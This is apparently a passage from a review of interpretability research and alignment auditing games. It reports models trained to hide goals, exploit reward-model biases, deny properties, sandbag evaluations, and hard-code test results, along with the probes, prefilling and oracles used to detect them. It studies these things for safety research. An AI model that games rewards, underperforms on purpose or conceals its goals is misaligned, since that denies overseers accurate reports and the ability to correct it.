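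The team trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, some training requests asked the model to count the words in a harmful text, and some test requests asked it to repeat such a text in capitals. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

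The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single dictionary item could not fit the training data. About 20 items together fit it and also handled new requests of the familiar kinds, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

This prediction clearly failed. It was risky, because someone who trusted linear probes had no reason to expect autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar requests. The team published the prediction together with the result, but researchers who had spent years on sparse autoencoders had little motive to invent a failure. The result counts against the sparse-dictionary hypothesis. It also supports the linear representation hypothesis, because one direction separated harmful from harmless requests even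 in forms absent from the probe's training data.

Smith and colleagues later doubted whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should have won. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the autoencoder's dictionary may lack some of those concepts or contain distorted versions of them. They found some evidence that the autoencoder loses information. When they trained linear probes on its reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

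If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, the autoencoder may have worked as designed. Smith and colleagues point out that this could still be a fundamental problem, because people want to detect things like harmful intent. All these explanations came after the result, and none has yet led to a successful new prediction. The team cited the failure as one reason for doing less research on sparse autoencoders.

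### A hundred more tasks

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and happy tweets. They too had expected autoencoders to help, especially when training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

They imagined a practitioner who wants the best probe for each task, and used a procedure that they call the "quiver of arrows":

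1. The practitioner trains five standard kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data.
2. The practitioner adds probes based on sparse autoencoders to the options, and picks and measures again.
3. The difference between the two test scores is the value of having the autoencoders.

This avoids choosing among the many versions of autoencoders by their results on the test data, which would make the best one look good partly by luck.

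With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose one for up to 40 tasks, but the average score did not improve. Because wrong labels make validation data unreliable, Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case by comparing one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no benefit.

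They also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating sentences or altering names. Logistic regression usually performed better on the changed data. On one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the autoencoder probe relied on eight items, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant item raised the score by 0.024. This repair was possible because the items were readable, but the autoencoder probe still had no overall advantage.

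In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the improvements disappeared once it looked hard for a strong baseline. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic had found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, because they could combine evidence from the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe with its own attention mechanism. Positive results that lack a strong baseline therefore deserve less weight than they first received. Some positive results have survived a proper comparison. Smith and colleagues cite one in which autoencoders were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, but they consider such cases rather niche.

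### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods for steering a model. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and the method has to make it bring in a concept, such as baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the scoring. Another language model gives each text 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

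score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

A text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by adding so much baseball to a poem that it becomes nonsense. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with a sparse autoencoder, and other simple methods also beat the autoencoder.

Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is the main 2026 result in the autoencoders' favour. *AxBench* had used one steering strength for every dictionary item and labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each item and took their labels from the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled an item "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a standard form of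 fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still fell short of prompting.

So *AxBench* had understated what autoencoders can do, partly because many items had poor labels. But the autoencoder and LoRA scores are not directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the items that best matched a tag, while the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better with their labels than with the old ones, which suggests that their concepts were easier. Casper had objected to Anthropic's hand-picked steering demonstrations on similar grounds.

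The benchmark may be at fault in places. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly included the concept but scored zero for it. They also think prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. But it is the right baseline for someone who wants a poem about baseball. It is less suitable when telling the model what one wants would defeat the purpose, as when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and see its main value in research. For example, if strengthening an item labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

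### Finding what nobody was looking for

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that most of these experiments test the wrong skill. They test how well a method detects concepts that someone has already labelled, but sparse autoencoders need no labels, so their advantage should be in discovering concepts nobody has labelled. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

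In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while preparing the data that one of the autoencoder's features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. A linear probe could have learned this accidental difference without anyone noticing. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, so the probe benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

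Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a dictionary item that identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known data set, because many of those labels were wrong. But they could also find such faults without an autoencoder, by reading the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest, so autoencoders need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery as much as for detection.

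The reply has some merit, because researchers originally used sparse autoencoders partly in the hope of finding unexpected features. But it makes a smaller claim, since researchers had also hoped for a list of the features a model uses, which is more ambitious than a tool for suggesting hypotheses. The examples also concern faults in data sets, whereas safety researchers mostly want to discover unexpected things about models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders were mainly useful for investigating data. To support the larger claim, investigators with an autoencoder would have to find a hidden property of a model more often, or with fewer resources, than equally skilled investigators without one.

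### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of comparisons. A scan covers thousands of small regions. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and researchers apply it to 10,000 regions where nothing is happening, about 500 will appear to respond.

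A network with random parameters can serve as a control for interpretability methods. It has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that compare probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions.

| What the probe predicted | Trained model | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with randomised versions |
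|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, an early Google language model | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers do better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m, a small open model | Every layer does better | The final layers do better |

The film review result is easier to explain than the salmon result. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a random network still produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful". The probe can learn this difference even though the network has not learned what either word means. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove the effect, because the information really is in the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed it.

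The experiment on places shows how much of a high probe score a control can reproduce. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. A probe on the embeddings alone, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, reached about 0.45. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised all the layers, a probe on the last layer still reached about 0.38.

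Suppose the last layer of the trained model has an R² of 0.50 (an invented figure). The score would be 0.38 if the layers had learned nothing, so their training accounts for a gain of only 0.12. The gain over the embeddings is only 0.05. Comparing 0.50 with zero would suggest that the layers have built a rough map of the world. The score is correct, but these smaller gains support a much smaller claim.

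In the actual experiment, the trained model improved only slightly on the control, but by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. The control kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the layers had learned. Randomising the embeddings as well would measure the effect of training as a whole.

### Readable items from an untrained network

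In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a null control, on randomised versions of those models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after seeing texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which words in other texts would activate it.

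In many settings, random networks scored similarly to trained ones. The random networks' scores fell close to chance only in a further control, where Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word no longer had a consistent vector.

In the untrained models, one item responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Random layers preserve enough information about which word is present for an autoencoder to recover it, and an item that responds to a single word is easy to describe correctly. A high readability score may therefore reflect the words in the text more than anything the network has learned.

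Bayes' rule shows how much this matters, again with invented probabilities. Let T be the hypothesis that an autoencoder has recovered features the network learned, and R the hypothesis that its readable items come from the words alone. Suppose a high readability score has a probability of 0.9 under T. Before anyone ran the control, a researcher might have given it a probability of 0.1 under R. Starting from even odds, a high score would then raise the probability of T to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If random networks also usually score highly, its probability under R should be more like 0.8, and the same score raises the probability of T only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. A result on an untrained network can therefore remove most of the evidence for T that a result on a trained one provides.

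This objection applies less to *Towards Monosemanticity* than to later work. As Heap and colleagues note, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a random one in 2023, and the random one scored clearly lower. Heap and colleagues also found that randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The control therefore casts most doubt on readability scores for large models, which are the ones that matter for safety, but it does not affect evidence from steering.

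Heap and colleagues measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some of these broad items still matched their descriptions. Items from random networks stayed tied to one or a few words, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A score that rewarded both breadth and readability would separate learned concepts from mere words much better than readability alone. In chess, where a useful concept is less likely to correspond to a single symbol, Karvonen and colleagues had already found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

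### Random dictionaries and different dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the network unchanged and randomise the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this on Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder normally learns a direction for each dictionary item. In the paper's strict control, every direction stayed at its random starting value. In a looser control, directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (within about 37 degrees).

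The looser control performed about as well as ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. However, calling this control "near random" overstates its randomness, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training determines where that component points.

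The strict control is more informative. It did worse than ordinary autoencoders at reconstructing activations (0.58 against 0.85) and editing facts (about 0.60 against 0.73), so ordinary autoencoders do learn something useful for those tasks. But in one of the main comparisons, random directions did as well as learned ones at detecting a concept with a single item, with an accuracy of 0.70. The dictionary had 73,728 items, so at least one was likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance, a problem similar to the one in the salmon study.

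Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

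Two autoencoders trained on the same network should largely agree if they recover its true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their items. Differences between networks might explain the low agreement between versions of GPT-2, but they can't explain this result. TopK autoencoders were less stable than an older type, even though they did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

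One possible defence is that each dictionary contains a different sample from a longer list of real features. If two dictionaries each drew 131,000 features at random from this list, an overlap of 30% would mean that the list had about 440,000. If both favoured common features, as autoencoders do, the list would have to be longer still. If this defence is right, much larger dictionaries should agree much better. Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Such a dictionary is enough for someone looking for hypotheses, but not for checking every feature in a model, as Olah hopes to do.

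### Two circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem, and it can occur even when every measurement is exact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is either 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives:

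- With only A left on, Y still equals X.
- With only B left on, Y still equals X.
- With both on, Y equals X, as before.

All three circuits pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the third, which is the only complete one, and cannot decide between the other two because A and B are interchangeable. A different intervention separates the three. If researchers force A to be 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if the circuit consisted only of B. Forcing B to be 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units.

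Real networks often have backup routes of this kind. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate (the *hydra effect*). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many remained after the researchers kept only the smallest circuits that reproduced the behaviour.

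This matters for safety because a developer who found and disabled circuit A to stop a dangerous behaviour would fail, since B would still produce it. It also makes evidence against circuits harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from large models and did relatively little harm, which could mean that the heads were unimportant or that other heads compensated for their loss.

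### What better statistics could repair

Several of these problems have known remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They would then report its uncertainty and test it against null controls. If they run a method on *B* randomised networks, and *k* of these score at least as well as the real one, the chance of such a result when there is nothing to find is at most about

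p = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*).

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 networks, p is about 0.01. Some controls, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model, so computing time is a weak reason to leave them out. The proposal does, however, exempt exploratory work that aims only to suggest hypotheses.

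Many of the field's improved methods are statistical precautions, such as limiting how complicated a probe can be, which weakens the objection that the field needs better methods more than better statistics. A more serious objection is that a p-value shows only that a score is unlikely to be an accident. DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar requests would have failed even with a good p-value, because the autoencoders detected something real but a simpler method detected it better.

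Researchers also cannot use a null control to choose between two circuits that fit the same evidence. They need new interventions to do that, and in a large network they do not know in advance which ones will separate the candidates. Under the proposal, they would report every circuit that fits until they find those interventions. A developer who wanted to remove the behaviour would then at least know that disabling one of the circuits might not be enough.

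## Blind tests in which the right answer is known

An auditing game can test whether sparse autoencoders really help investigators to find what nobody was looking for. Olah's team had devised one for image models by 2019, and researchers now play it with language models in five steps:

1. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal.
2. The team checks that the training worked, for example with tasks that the model can do well only if it has the property.
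3. It usually trains the model further to deny the property when asked.
4. Investigators who don't know what the property is study the model with a fixed set of tools and a limit on their time.
5. They submit a verdict, and a judge compares it with the truth.

Auditing games come closer than any other experiment in the field to a fair test of its central safety promise, that researchers can find hidden dangers by looking inside a model. Nobody can check such a finding in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what tendencies the model has. The organisers of an auditing game do know, so they can tell whether the investigators are right. They can also repeat the game without the tools that use the model's internals and measure what those tools contributed by the drop in success.

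### A model that plays to its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game and published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. Marks's team wrote documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 mistaken preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. The team trained the target on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences while concealing its goal of getting high scores from reward models, even where their preferences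 were mistaken.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing any of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the goal.

That is a good result for auditing, but interpretability may deserve little of the credit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that interpretability tools had helped auditors win this game by letting them trace the model's odd behaviour to its training data. A follow-up project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's training data, but failed with one trained on text that did not include the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for documents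 that revealed the fault. Outside auditors often have no access to the training data, and a fault that arises by accident may not come from any particular document.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again to separate the two contributions. They gave agents a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder were trained only on general text. To win, an agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented mistakes in reward models.

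| What the agents could search | What the tools for reading internals added |
|---|---|
| No training data | NLAs raised success from under 3% to between 12% and 15%; sparse autoencoders did not help |
| All the training data | NLAs raised success; sparse autoencoders did not help |
| Only the part containing the invented documents | NLAs added nothing, because agents found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model" |

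Knowledge of the internals added a little that access to the data did not. Without the data, agents with the best tool still failed at least 85% of the time on a single problem, far short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found.

The test was also not fully blind. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old scheme undervalued it. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports they had marked by hand, then finalised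 it before grading the rest.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench provides a broader basis for comparing tools than one hidden goal in one model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, in four ways. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

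An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools used only text. In the most successful, a helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. This raised success to 58.0%. Having the target write the user's side of a conversation gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its reply gave 51.6%. When the agent had to write the inputs for these methods itself, without the helper model, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

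Five other tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle (described below) and two kinds of steering. How much each tool helped depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internals tools | Text-only tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs |
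| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points | Text completion succeeded in 82.6% of runs |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points | No gain above 2.1 points |

A tool can lower success by distracting the agent. Steering the target models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because they often output confessions to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time on those.

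Sparse autoencoders had one notable success. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. In one such model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, and in 8 of 16 when the autoencoder showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But on the same model the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. Another group of targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No tool that examined the models' internals helped with these. When the targets had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession.

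The agent was part of the problem. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how they package a tool to matter less as agents improve, so their ranking applies to these tools as used by this agent.

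### Secrets that models keep

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set investigators a smaller task. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. The first gave hints about a secret word, as in the party game Taboo. The second followed instructions hidden in base64 code. The third gave advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. A small language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

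When the models were answering ordinary questions, words and features taken from their activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a good null control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This helped only with the base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

The ranking changed when the auditor asked for the secret outright. The best method was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes the sentence. Prefilling and its variants succeeded more than 90% of the time with the base64 instructions and the user's sex. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually improved on reading the model's reply, but by less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because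 a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations contain little information about it.

The history of the Taboo models should make readers cautious about other results. The earlier paper *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reported that the logit lens clearly showed the unspoken word "smile" in layers 30 to 37 while the model was giving hints. In a footnote to the later paper, Cywiński and colleagues explain that they had trained their first Taboo models on almost nothing but the secret, which biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that use model internals "unrealistically effective". After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, all methods were largely ineffective on Taboo when the auditor asked for the word directly.

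### Asking the activations a question

Most tools for reading activations produce lists of words or dictionary items that someone still has to interpret. Several newer methods train a language model to do the interpreting.

An *activation oracle* is a copy of the target with extra training, which accepts activations as input along with a written question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add each activation vector *v* from the target at a placeholder token in the question, where the oracle's own activation is *h*:

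*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|.

The scaling makes the addition as large as the activation already there. The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next in a passage. They were then asked about secrets, which the training had not covered.

The oracles beat every earlier method based on internals at finding the three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues had studied. On Taboo they were right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internals method, and on the base64 instructions they were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three. On a fourth task, identifying what kind of harmful advice a model had been trained on, they did about as well as an existing internals method and slightly better than text-only methods.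 Karvonen and colleagues add that simple prompting already works well for some practical problems, such as spotting invented facts.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make such answers easier to check. Their encoder, which doesn't see the question, reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder then answers the question from those concepts alone, so a reader can look up which concepts an answer was based on.

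Huang and colleagues asked a small Llama model for a large prime number and included the answer in the question as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, the model tended to describe a clever technique it had not used. The decoder mentioned the shortcut much more often. It did so best without the restriction to 16 concepts, but removing that restriction also removes the means of checking the decoder's answer. The researchers could tell from text alone that the model needed the shortcut, because it could not answer the same question without it.

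A decoder can also produce an explanation that nobody can confirm. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but the decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time. To support these explanations, Huang and colleagues report that a concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. The description of that concept also mentions full stops, so it may be active on many texts unrelated to the law. Counting how often it is among the most active concepts on harmless requests would be a useful control.

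Natural language autoencoders do not need a question. One model, the verbaliser *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and another, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from the text. Training reduces the average error

|*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))|².

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. An unprompted remark is stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question, because an oracle could guess the answer. But the formula doesn't require the text to be true.

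All of these methods explain a network with another, equally opaque network. Karvonen and colleagues concede that using oracles means giving up the aim of understanding mechanisms in exchange for convenience. The oracles' answers are therefore not mechanistic explanations in the narrow technical sense until a causal test confirms them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such tests for some of their findings. In one, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and converted the edit into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

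### How often the descriptions are wrong

Oracles give an answer even when they have little information. To test whether they can do more than recover the text the target model has just read, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave oracles the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the special training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, although they had no reason to hide the facts.

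*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of oracles for Qwen3 models in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

NLAs produce false statements about the target's input text at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a substantial rate, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. In one case, the verbaliser's output included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Statements about a text's general theme are more reliable than names and quotations. Statements that recur at several tokens are also more reliable. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they had no equivalent way to check statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones auditors want.

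A good reconstruction score does not guarantee true descriptions. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, reports an experiment in which researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that they could paraphrase an NLA's descriptions or translate them into French with little loss of reconstruction, which makes a secret code between the two models unlikely. But this test would miss a consistent error, for example if the verbaliser always described cats as dogs and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap.

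Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by adding a judge that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. They used the judge only briefly at the end of training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. All their measures improved quickly early in training, but two later declined even as reconstruction continued to improve. One of the two was how well the descriptions revealed when a book was written.

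They also compared NLAs with reading the text. Qwen3-8B was better at judging when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language, from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage itself. The descriptions therefore contained knowledge that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the passage alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model may gain little from an NLA on tasks like these, but an auditor investigating the strongest available model has no stronger one to use. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other internals methods did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change in the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

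### Knowing that there is something to find

In most of these games, the investigators know that the model has a hidden property. AuditBench also allows ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones. Someone auditing a real model has to consider that nothing may be wrong with it, and a false alarm can have serious consequences.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models to test for false alarms. The game, run at the UK AI Security Institute, had five models. Two had learned to *sandbag*, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the organisers had added to mislead the investigators. With up to 160 person-hours and access to transcripts, prompting and linear probes, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly.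 They flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

Text-only methods failed because the organisers had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them. This is the clearest case in which investigators learned more from a model's internals than from its text, although the tool was a plain probe. Training a model on a single correct answer worked better still and restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. With one team of investigators and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates.

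Anthropic had more success on an easier task, detecting models that had been trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three such models and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

False alarms matter more when hidden goals are rare. Suppose an auditor detects 90% of models that have a hidden goal and raises a false alarm on 20% of those that don't. If half the models have one, 82% of the alarms are correct (0.45 / 0.55). If only one model in a hundred has one, about 4% are correct (0.009 / 0.207). A game in which every model has a hidden goal can't measure the false-alarm rate, so a developer can't use its success rate alone to judge how far to trust an alarm.

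### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces. However, Taylor and colleagues note that the organisers of their test trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might, which could make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. A model that had to work out that it should sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning.

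The usual defence of these games, that no other setting supplies a known answer, is a good reason to run them, and they remain the best way to compare tools. But a tool's success rate on planted faults is not an estimate of its success rate on natural ones, and even the comparison between tools can depend on how the organisers trained the targets. Training that leaves readable traces in the activations favours tools that use a model's internals, so the fact that other tools beat them in AuditBench is stronger evidence against them. Training on documents also favours text completion, because a model that continues plain text may reproduce its training documents.

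Supporters of interpretability can also argue that text-only tools win these games because today's models are poor at concealment. If a model hid its goals more skilfully, its text might reveal nothing, and its internals would be the only evidence. The failure of text-only methods in the sandbagging game is consistent with this. In AuditBench, however, stronger training against confession also eliminated the benefit of the internals tools, so there is little evidence yet that they would still work when text-only tools fail.

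Natural faults occasionally have a cause that researchers can confirm. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to investigate why it sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. One success is weak evidence of how often the method works, but a developer could record every hypothesis that an NLA suggests and count how many prove correct.

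## Use in checking and monitoring released models

Unlike an auditing game, a check of a model that a company is about to release has no known answer, so the evidence about such models consists of individual cases. In judging the benefit to safety, it matters whether work on the model's internals changed a decision or was only done alongside it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

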